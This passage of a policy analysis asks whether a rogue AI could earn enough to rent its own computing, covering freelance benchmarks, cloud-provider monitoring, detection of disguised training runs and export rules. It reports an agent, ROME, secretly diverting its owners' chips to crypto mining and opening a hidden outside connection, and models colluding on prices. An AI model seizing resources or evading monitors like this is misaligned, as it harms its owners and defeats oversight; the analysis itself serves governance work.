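Online freelancing needs no premises, and customers describe the job in advance. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the result. In the July 2026 results from the Center for AI Safety, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best score when the index began, less than a year earlier, was 2.5%.

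The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and paid $200, according to Scale, the company that runs the index with the Center. If the success rate is the same at every price, Fable 5 would earn an average of $31.60 per attempt at a $200 project (0.158 × $200). The Center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. An agent that spent the full amount every time would pay $949 for each accepted project and earn $200. To break even, it could spend no more than $31.60 per attempt, about a fifth of the limit. The Center set the limit high enough that most projects would finish below it, so the true cost per attempt is under $150.

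The $31.60 and the $24 rent don't belong in the same budget, even though $31.60 is very close to the $30 in the growth example if the AI makes one attempt a day. The rent is for a much smaller open-weight model, which would probably succeed less often than Fable 5.

Success rates on the index also leave out the work of getting hired. A freelancer whose clients rejected five jobs out of six would soon lose them all. An agent could improve its record by taking only the jobs it does well, but the Center found that agents tend to overrate their own work. Adding a second agent to criticise each draft helped. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's tasks are well defined and self-contained, so even high scores would not show that an AI could do a freelancer's whole job.

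### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

One agent has tried to make money without anyone asking it to. While a research team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba was training an agent called ROME, the agent diverted some of the team's chips to mining cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations for a digital currency's network in return for payment. It also opened a hidden connection to an outside server. The researchers at first thought the activity was an ordinary break-in, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026).

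Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) explains that cryptocurrency lets agents enter the economy by exchanging funds and setting up businesses. The incident is good evidence that an agent may seek resources without instructions, but it does little to show that an agent could support itself, because neither account gives any earnings and ROME was using chips that its owners paid for. Mining is unlikely to cover the rent of a machine, since an owner whose chip could earn more from mining than from rent would mine with it instead of renting it out.

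### Why competition could leave nothing over

If an AI does become good enough to sell its work, lawful companies can sell the same kind of work using cheaper hardware and models that are at least as good. Competition among them pushes the price down towards their costs. An outlaw AI with higher costs would lose money at that price.

In the earlier costing, a 100-million-token run cost $7.61 on a busy shared machine and $30.44 on one that stood idle three quarters of the time. A company with steady orders could charge $9.13, a 20% markup. At that price, an outlaw with the mostly idle machine would lose $21.31 on every job. Cheaper computing wouldn't make the outlaw profitable, because it would also lower the company's price.

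SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang, who followed 49,610 freelancers on the platform Upwork from 2021 to early 2026. In the kinds of work most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Education, work history and client ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, and the hourly rate became a better one. An AI with no reputation can therefore win work more easily by charging less, but its competitors can do the same.

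On Upwork, the number of contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in the year to early 2026, while average pay per contract fell 13%, according to 虎嗅网's *AI冲击自由职业小额合同* (2026), a Chinese analysis of freelance platforms. Upwork has acknowledged that AI is hurting contracts worth $500 or less, since many clients can do these jobs themselves with a chatbot. The median project in the Remote Labor Index is in that price range, so such jobs may disappear as models become able to do them.

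But competition doesn't always remove the profit. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Sellers may also try to cooperate to keep prices up. In a simulated market described in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals but soon sold below it.

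An outlaw AI might earn the most in the period after a model learns to do a job and before the price of that work adjusts. But lawful sellers would normally have a head start of some months, because they can use closed models.

### Crime, stolen computing and human helpers

The competition argument applies only to an AI that sells lawful work and pays for its machines. An AI can make money from crime without having to undercut lawful firms, though criminals with the same models may still compete with it.

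A copy that earned only $5 a day on a hijacked machine would make a profit every day until the owner noticed. If that took ten days, the median time companies take to detect an intruder, the copy would earn $50, so setting it up would have to cost less than $50 for it to make a profit overall.

A human accomplice could provide a bank account and an identity, and could also pay the bills. Running one small copy of an AI is cheap. The $40,000 that Luna's budget lost by September would rent an A100 at $1 an hour for more than four and a half years. An AI with a generous supporter therefore doesn't need to be profitable, but it can't grow beyond what the supporter will pay for. In that case, the analyst should treat the human as the actor and assess that person's budget.

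### Is it easier to block the earning or the renting?

Participants in a forum debate disagreed about when to stop an AI that pays for its own computing power. One participant thought that crime would be hard to prevent but that stopping the AI from paying for computing power would be relatively easy. He added that a larger group of AI workers would be easier to detect and shut down.

Others doubted that anyone could cut off the supply of machines. Many suitable chips are already in private hands around the world, people can act as intermediaries, and some countries might keep looser rules than others. One participant said he had rented three machines with eight H100s each in the previous week without any identity check. But the main defender of this view claimed only that AIs of about human level would be hard to shut down completely. He expected that the world could keep them from most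 of the chip supply, and did not argue that they could take over or do great damage with what remained.

The growth formula shows that a control can work without stopping every rental. If checks forced the AI in the first example to rent through a middleman at double the price, it would pay $48 a day and earn $30, and the population of copies would collapse. The same control would hardly affect a copy that made $200 a day from crime, because it would still keep $152. To stop an AI with a high income, providers would have to refuse its business or find and close its machines. Making rental more difficult is therefore most useful against AIs that earn little, and present evidence suggests that all AIs currently do.

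### Is the best open model too expensive for an outlaw?

A forum writer raised another objection in 2026. He said that running a very large open-weight model such as Kimi K3 on one's own machines is so difficult and expensive that people who manage it become briefly famous online. An outlaw AI would have to compete for those machines with companies and governments that can use the same models or better ones. He compared this with owning GPT-3. It could have made someone rich in 2011, but a business built on it today would lose to rivals with newer models.

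A reader replied that future models will be much cheaper to run. The writer answered that everyone else's models will improve too, and that an outlaw's model should be judged against them. This answer is strong where the AI has to win customers from rivals, but weaker for crime, where an attack may need only a fixed level of ability.

Running many agents on the same machine makes it easier to cover the rent. Eight H100s cost $526 a day at the October price, so one agent earning $30 a day would lose $496. Forty agents sharing the machine and earning $30 each would bring in $1,200 and keep $674. It takes 18 agents to break even, so an AI can afford the large model only if it can find work for that many almost from the start or has enough savings to cover its losses until it can.

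### Signs that an AI is close to paying its way

An analyst should look for these results, preferably from an open-weight model:

- A real business stays profitable for several months after paying for its computing at market rents. Revenue alone is not enough, and neither is a margin on goods that leaves out the tokens.
- The model finds its own customers and obtains its own accounts, with no developer supplying a bank account or repairing the system when it fails.
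- In freelance work, the average payment per attempt exceeds the computing cost per attempt, including the attempts that clients reject.
- Profit per copy holds up when ten or a hundred copies look for work in the same market.
- Copies stay in operation longer than they take to earn back their set-up cost, which was 50 days in the first example.
- Investigators find rented machines that an AI has paid for from its own earnings, with no human customer behind the account.

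## What cloud providers can detect and refuse

A cloud provider knows who is paying for a machine, how many chips it has and how long the customer keeps it, but usually doesn't know which model the customer is running or what it writes. The provider could therefore notice a company secretly training a very large model, but would have little chance of noticing someone who rented eight chips and used a downloaded model to attack a hospital.

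### Who owns the chips

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Josh You (2026) in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Such totals are rough, and in most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high end is about twice the low end. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

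Regulating only the five companies would leave out the 29% of computing power they don't own, about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. That is equivalent to 725,000 machines with eight H100 chips each. Many of those chips are not for rent, but an attacker may need only one machine. The five companies' share could also shrink. They accounted for slightly over half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026, and Epoch AI notes that other customers led the growth.

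Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while computing power measured in H100-equivalents grew 2.6-fold. An H100-equivalent counts only arithmetic, but a model's speed also depends on memory and on the links between chips. A rule that exempted customers below a fixed number of H100-equivalents would therefore loosen over time. On these figures, a customer just under the limit could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier (4.6 / 2.6).

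Dozens of smaller firms also rent out chips. The October survey of H100 prices used in the costing above covered 34 providers. Some smaller firms supply the largest cloud companies. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Microsoft gets some of its computing power from smaller clouds and rents it to its own customers, so the owner of a machine may not know who is using it. Private owners also rent out spare machines, sometimes a single gaming PC, through online marketplaces. The marketplace handles the payment and the owner controls the hardware, but it's possible that neither has staff to investigate customers.

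Someone who buys a machine outright has no provider to detect or refuse what they run. Epoch AI's count leaves out gaming cards, and one of these might be enough for a human-level AI if Byrnes is right. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that proposals for monitoring AI hardware generally leave out consumer chips too.

### Four jobs for a provider

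The best-known proposal for using cloud providers as a point of control is *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which suggests that providers could secure, record, verify and enforce.

Securing means protecting customers' models from theft, with locks and guards as well as network security. Heim and colleagues thought good providers could already stop most opportunistic thieves if customers also took precautions, but almost certainly couldn't stop state-backed hackers. These measures can't restrict access to weights that a developer has published.

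For billing, cloud providers already record who rented which machines and when. These records rarely prevent an attack, but they can help investigators trace one afterwards.

To verify a customer, a cloud provider checks who they are and whether their work matches what they declared. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a know-your-customer rule, modelled on the rules for banks, that would require providers to establish who is buying large amounts of computing power. For a risky client, a bank may commission an intelligence report on the company's ultimate owners. A cloud provider could afford that for a customer who spends $100 million, but not for one who spends $300.

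Enforcement means slowing, limiting or ending a customer's access. A provider can easily close an account, but blocking one particular model is much harder because the provider would have to look at the customer's code or data to know the model was there. Heim and colleagues mention that a provider might switch off an AI that behaves like a computer worm. In practice, the provider would have to notice the behaviour and then shut down the whole account.

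The proposal concentrates on the most advanced AI, which few customers have the computing power to train or to run at large scale. It was not meant to catch everyone who might misuse a small rented machine, and because it doesn't, it does not answer the whole rented-cloud argument.

### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues drew on interviews with providers and on published privacy policies to establish what providers collect.

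| Information | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
| Number of chips and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Only by changing how the work runs, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | As above |
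| Code, data and model | No | – |

The second row is the hardest to fake, and it gives an upper limit on how much computation a customer could have done:

operations = chips × top speed of each chip × share of top speed achieved × time

Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of their top speed. At a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, the run would need about 38,000 chips, so their estimate looks somewhat high. The table compares their estimate with two other jobs, using the October rent of $2.74 per chip-hour.

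| Job | H100s | Time | Chip-hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attack on a network like Zero Energy | 8 | 15.4 hours | 123 | $338 |
| 1,000 agents, ten to a machine | 800 | 30 days | 576,000 | $1.6 million |
| Training run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 60,000 | 90 days | 130 million | $355 million |

The training run uses about a million times as many chip-hours as the attack. Very few customers could place an order that large, and the provider would probably know all of them and could ask what the chips were for. To the provider, the attack looks like a day's work by a student or a small company. An analyst can make the same comparison for any threat by estimating its chip-hours and how many ordinary customers rent that much.

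Large training runs also have a distinctive pattern of power use. All the chips process a batch of text, exchange their results, update the weights and start again, often about once a second, so their power use rises and falls together. Inference, in which a model answers users, has no such shared cycle, because requests arrive at different times and the machines handling them don't have to wait for one another. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which training's simultaneous peaks left only about 3% of a data centre's power capacity spare, compared with about 21% for inference.

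### How well tests recognise training

In 2026 several groups tested whether these physical signs are enough to tell training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The runs included language models answering questions, scientific simulations and cryptocurrency mining. Their program told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and mislabelled 3.06% of the other work as training.

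These readings come from software on the machine, which a dishonest operator could alter. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a sensor around the power cables of one H200 chip. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were new to their program.

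Both groups also disguised training as other work. Rahman and Tajdari's program recognised as little as 43% of the hardest cases. Gargiulo and Kulp's program detected nearly all of the disguised training after they added a rule for the most difficult kind. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so hiding a large run could make it much more expensive.

A single power meter for the whole building would be simpler than a sensor on every chip, which would be expensive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute recordings. The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73% of the recordings, but over a full day they still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with this disguise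 took 93% to 267% more computing power. The study's main weakness is that all its data came from a simulated data centre.

In a later study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried the reverse approach of learning what permitted work looks like and flagging everything else. He recorded the current drawn by one H200 GPU while it ran a language model or sat idle. The resulting monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training that he scored, typically within three seconds. It failed when the recording of permitted work was incomplete or corrupt, sometimes without any sign that something was wrong.

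These results make it plausible that inspectors could enforce a limit on large training runs. But all four studies were about detecting training, and the rented-cloud argument is mostly about inference. None of them tested whether harmful inference can be distinguished from harmless inference. A model breaking into a company and a model repairing the company's software both read text, write tokens and run programs, and there is no obvious reason why they should draw different amounts of power. In Kimpson's set-up, inference was the permitted work, so an attacker running a language model would appear to be doing the work they had declared.

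Detecting training might help against someone who retrains an open model to remove its safeguards, but the provider would not know what the model had learned. Many lawful customers also retrain open models, for example to make them better at legal or medical work.

### Nine hits and ten thousand false alarms

Even a good test for dangerous users would run into trouble because such users are rare. Suppose a million people rent machines and ten of them are dangerous. A test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It finds nine dangerous users, along with about 10,000 innocent ones. In general,

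share of flagged users who are dangerous = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of all users who are dangerous, s the share of those that the test catches, and f the share of innocent users it flags. Here the answer is 0.09%, or about one in 1,100. If a member of staff needed an hour to look into each case, the job would take one person more than five years. For half of the flagged users to be dangerous, the test could flag only about one innocent user in 111,000.

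| Users tested | Dangerous users among them | False-alarm rate | Dangerous users caught | Innocent users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 1% | 9 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 |
| The 1,000 biggest customers | 5 | 1% | 4 or 5 | 10 |

The last row shows the case where half of the dangerous users are among the biggest customers. In that case, a provider can investigate every alarm in a few days, which is a strong reason to concentrate on large orders. But concentrating on large orders would not catch an attacker who needs only eight chips for a day.

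High reported accuracy often hides this problem. When Rahman and Tajdari's program labelled a run as training, it was right 97% of the time, but well over half of the runs in their data were training. On a cloud where only one machine in a thousand was training a model, the same program would be right about 3% of the time when it applied that label. An analyst who sees an accuracy figure should check the share of positive cases in the test data and ask what that share would be among real customers. In 2024, when the best comparable program had an error rate of 5%, Heim and colleagues thought that rate could be far too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

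The meaning of a false-alarm rate also depends on the period it covers. A rate of 1% per five-minute recording means about three false alarms a day at a single site, since a day has 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues got the rate down to 0.1% per day-long run by combining evidence from many recordings. Kimpson's single-chip monitor gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip did the same, a provider with 10,000 chips would get about 27,000 false alarms a day.

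Better evidence exists, but it usually comes late. With ten dangerous users in a million, a sign has to be about 100,000 times as common among dangerous users as among the others before a flagged person is more likely to be dangerous than not. Power readings fall far short of that, but a complaint from a company under attack might be strong enough if it includes the attacking machine's internet address. The provider can look up who rented the machine and shut it down, but by then the attack has started. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run against Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so a provider that acted within 12 hours would have interrupted at least half of those runs. The attacker could continue from another machine if the agent had saved its progress.

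### Do customer checks still help if inference spreads?

Ord thinks customer checks, data centre monitoring and export controls on chips will probably do less to limit the spread of AI as more of a model's ability comes from inference. Training works best with all the chips in one place, whereas inference can run in many places and many more companies can supply it.

If each of 34 providers independently turned away 90% of dangerous applicants, someone who applied to all of them would still have a 97% chance of getting a machine (1 − 0.9³⁴). If one provider checked nobody, the chance would be 100%. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because customers could otherwise move to places with looser rules.

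A check can still be worth having if it only adds cost and delay. If nine in ten providers refuse an applicant, they will need ten applications on average. At two days each, these would take almost three weeks, and every application leaves a record. A determined gang would put up with this, but someone with little skill or patience might not. An AI with no human accomplice to pass the identity checks could find it even harder.

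Large deployments are also easier to find than single attacks, because each copy adds to the bill. The 1,000 agents in the table need 800 H100s for a month, and a provider would probably notice a new customer ordering that many. Split across 34 providers, the same order is about three machines each, which is ordinary. Banks face the same problem when criminals split one large payment into many small ones. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to keep records in a common form, so that someone can add them up across companies. Without such records, Ord's argument applies to large deployments nearly as much as to small ones.

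Ord doesn't conclude that governments should give up on controlling AI through computing power. The most capable models will probably still need a lot of it to train, and the evidence that large training runs can be detected has become stronger since he wrote. His point most weakens the case for using this approach on models that are already public, since limits on training can't recall them.

### Privacy and the burden on small firms

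Providers could learn much more by reading their customers' code and data, but Heim and colleagues reject this. Hospitals, banks and governments keep confidential records in the cloud, and providers promise not to look at them except in special circumstances, such as a legal order. Even measurements of a chip's activity might reveal something about a customer's data. Foreign customers may also avoid American providers if they suspect the American government is watching.

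One possible compromise is *confidential computing*. Some chips, including the H100, can run a program in a sealed area that even the owner of the machine can't read. The customer could then prove a single fact, such as which safety test a model had passed, without revealing anything else. In 2024 this use was still at the research stage. Customers who proved nothing could hide their work in the same way, so confidential computing would help only if providers refused to serve anyone without the required proof.

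Heim and colleagues expect little harm to competition, because their rules would apply only to providers with very large clusters and to customers whose work costs tens of millions of dollars or more. Rules meant to stop small rentals couldn't be limited in this way. Suppose an identity check costs a provider $20 (an invented figure). That would nearly double the cost of serving a newcomer who rents an eight-chip machine for one hour at $21.92, but add almost nothing to a bill of $1.6 million. Small firms and private owners depend more on small orders, so the checks would burden them more. A provider could spare most newcomers by checking only those who spend more than $1,000, but this would miss the $338 attack.

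## What the law controls and what it misses

The newest American rule on rented computing applies only to customers far bigger than someone who pays $338 for an attack. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo. In practice, "significant" means more than about 760 H100 chips. An attacker using one eight-chip machine has about 1% of that.

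To judge what a rule on computing power can stop, an analyst needs to know from its text whom it binds, which customers or uses trigger it, at what size it starts to apply, and who enforces it. News reports usually mention the trigger but often omit the size.

### The November 2026 rule

Since November 2023, American law has required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China or its subsidiaries abroad. In May 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, restated this rule in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. But a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in data centres owned by others outside China. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, firms such as Megaspeed built data centres across Southeast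 Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies.

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), deals with this by regulating the chips rather than the rental contract. Anyone who exports the chips or passes them on needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that serves such companies on a significant scale. In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking. If a data centre starts serving these companies later, its owner or operator needs the licence. For example, if a Malaysian data centre bought chips in 2025 to serve local banks and then rented 1,000 H100s to a Shanghai company in 2027, it would need a licence even though the chips had stayed in place.

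Whether the rule applies depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters. The rule covers Macau and the countries on the arms-embargo list. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. A criminal in Canada who rents from a German provider doesn't trigger the rule, however much computing power they rent.

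The Bureau enforces the rule and decides applications case by case. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that file monthly reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and other penalties, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

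### Converting the threshold into machines

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the size at which the rule starts as 12,000,000 units of "aggregate total processing performance", or TPP. For a single chip,

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and it would take about 758 of them to reach the threshold. At the October price of $2.74 an hour, renting that many would cost about $1.5 million a month.

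| Use | H100s | TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits | 8 | 0.13 million | 1% |
| The same model at 16 bits | 32 | 0.51 million | 4% |
| 1,000 agents, ten to a machine | 800 | 12.7 million | 106% |
| Training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days | 60,000 | 950 million | 7,900% |

A Chinese company could therefore run about 940 agents at one site without anyone needing a licence, or about 3,800 if each machine could run forty. Training is much harder to fit under the limit. At the training speed implied by the table's last row, 758 H100s would need almost 15 months to train the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, released in 2024. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the same chips about 19.5 years.

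The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and work as a whole. A company that rented 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites might have 7,000 chips without exceeding the limit at any of them. Unconnected sites are poorly suited to training one model, but they can run separate copies of a finished one. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on how the rule adds up computing power, so the details may change.

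In 2009 the Bureau gave its opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was outside the export rules, and it repeated this in 2014. According to the law firm Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the new rule narrows that position considerably but does not abandon it. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip analysts of that name, describes the rule as treating remote access to powerful chips as an export, which could wrongly suggest that every foreign rental now needs a licence.

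### The dispute over the rule

Supporters see the rule as a fix to existing policy. They argue that it makes little sense to bar a Chinese company from buying a chip but let it rent thousands of them across a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives this reason and says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by TechSpot, took that as proof that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule until the White House forced it to act. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce was obstructive for months.

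Industry's objections are partly about procedure. Commerce issued the 132-page rule without first asking for comments, and is now accepting them until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable". Companies that rented chips to Chinese customers could cite the Bureau's opinions of 2009 and 2014, so they have reason to worry about being punished for rentals they had understood to be lawful.

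The rule also faces a commercial objection. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That figure combines cancellations with delays, which may cost little. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued before the rule that American companies competing abroad would help hold off Chinese rivals.

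Other evidence suggests that the rule leaves large gaps. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reports that the Commerce Department, under both the current and previous administrations, has let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware in American data centres. Chips that stay in the United States are not exports. SemiAnalysis also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have already reached China, where no foreign cloud provider can cut off access to them.

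This dispute is mostly about competition between countries, and whichever side is right, little would change for a hospital facing an attacker with eight chips. The rule could still affect the rented-cloud argument indirectly, because Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models. If they have fewer chips for training, it may take longer for the next dangerous capability to appear in a model people can download. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to move their training to China and run finished models abroad, which would shorten the delay.

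### American cloud rules since 2024

The proposal that came closest to covering small rentals was the Commerce Department's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, from January 2024. It would have required American cloud providers to establish the identity of every foreign customer and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with hacking. The identity check had no minimum rental size, so it would have applied to a foreigner renting one machine for a day. It would not have covered American customers, or foreign providers with no American supplier.

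The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without issuing a final version of the proposed rule. The Trump administration then revoked the order that the reporting duty was based on, but left in place an older order that the identity checks are based on. Because a proposed rule isn't binding, an analyst should count these checks as a control only after finding a final version in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

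A week before that change of government, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a far more ambitious rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and the first export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Cloud providers would have helped enforce it. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that a provider could end up aiding a violation if a customer exported a model without a licence, so providers were supposed to ask customers about their plans.

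The diffusion rule had an allowance for small buyers. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* puts it at 26,900,000 TPP a year for each buyer, or about 1,700 H100s. The November threshold is less than half of that, but it counts the computing power that customers can use at a given time, while the allowance counted chips bought in a year.

In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Bureau announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. The November rule formally removed it, including the control on weights. Stealing a closed model and taking it abroad is still a crime, but the United States no longer has an export control specifically for model weights.

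Two narrower measures followed. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 made strict know-your-customer checks a condition of certain licences to sell chips to China, to stop buyers from passing computing power on to banned users. Congress has also considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would state explicitly that export controls can cover the remote use of a chip. The House of Representatives passed a version in September 2024 that lapsed in the Senate, then passed another in January 2026. The November rule relies on a 2018 export law. Explicit authority from Congress would make such a rule harder to challenge in court, but the Commerce Department would still choose the threshold.

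### Thresholds on training compute

Other laws cover models based on how much computation was used to make them. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models above 10²⁶ FLOP and puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

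Both laws place duties on the developer but none on a person who downloads a finished model and rents a machine to run it. In Europe, someone who retrains an open model may count as a developer. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this normally happens only if the retraining uses more than a third of the original training compute, and removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

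The threshold also stays the same when users spend more compute running a model. Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European line. At Ord's exchange rate between training and inference compute, a user who spent 37 times as much inference compute on each task would match the performance of a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. A task that normally costs $1 would then cost $37. Nobody has to report the extra computation, because it happens after training and on machines the developer doesn't run.

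That rate may not hold for a given task, but the example relies on it only across a 12.5-fold gap in training compute. Better training methods also weaken the thresholds. If training efficiency triples each year, as in the invented example earlier, a developer could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The European law's preamble closes one loophole by counting computation used to improve a model before release, such as generating synthetic training data, towards the threshold. This would include the searches a developer runs for distillation, but not a customer's long searches after release.

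### Repairing the thresholds

One fix is to make developers test their models with large inference budgets before release. The law could require scores at several budgets, rising until the scores level off or the budget reaches the most a plausible attacker could pay. This would cost developers little compared with training. AISI's figure for two Claude models is about $85 per run of 100 million tokens. At that price, testing a hundred tasks ten times each would cost $85,000, while renting the compute for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $355 million.

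The test budget should allow for falling prices, particularly if the developer plans to publish the weights and so can't withdraw them. The cost of running the same weights falls by a factor of only about 1.5 a year, so the allowance needn't be enormous. A test meant to remain valid for three years would need about 3.4 times the budget that an attacker can afford today.

Another fix is to base the threshold on capability, so that the strictest duties apply to any model that can do a specified dangerous task. Such a threshold must also specify the token budget for testing. If the law applied to models with a success rate of at least 20%, it would cover the model in AISI's illustration when tested with 50 million tokens, but not with 2 million.

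Legislators chose training compute for practical reasons. A developer can calculate it before training begins, and the figure leaves little to dispute afterwards. Capability tests come later and cost more. They can miss an ability, for example if the model gets too few attempts, and a developer that fears the result has an incentive to test badly. It's also hard to write a test for a danger nobody has thought of.

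The two measures work better together. Regulators can use a low compute threshold to decide who has to run the tests, then use the results to decide what the developer must do next. European law already partly does this, since the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its abilities. Small specialised systems, such as biological tools, would still fall below almost any compute threshold, so they need their own rules.

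### Controls on the model itself

A government can also try to control a model's release. In June 2026 a US executive order set up a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these arrangements as a licensing system in practice.

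The episode showed that a government can take a hosted model away from every customer within days. That was possible only because Anthropic held the weights. An order to withdraw a published model would leave the downloaded copies running, and American export rules generally don't cover information that is already public. Even for hosted models, it is uncertain how far the power extends. According to Wiley, the Bureau has historically held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export if they can't download it.

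Three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would give this kind of power a firmer basis in law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others.

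Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by much less than that, so by then anyone could probably download a model as capable as the best closed models of December 2026. The law could still affect later models.

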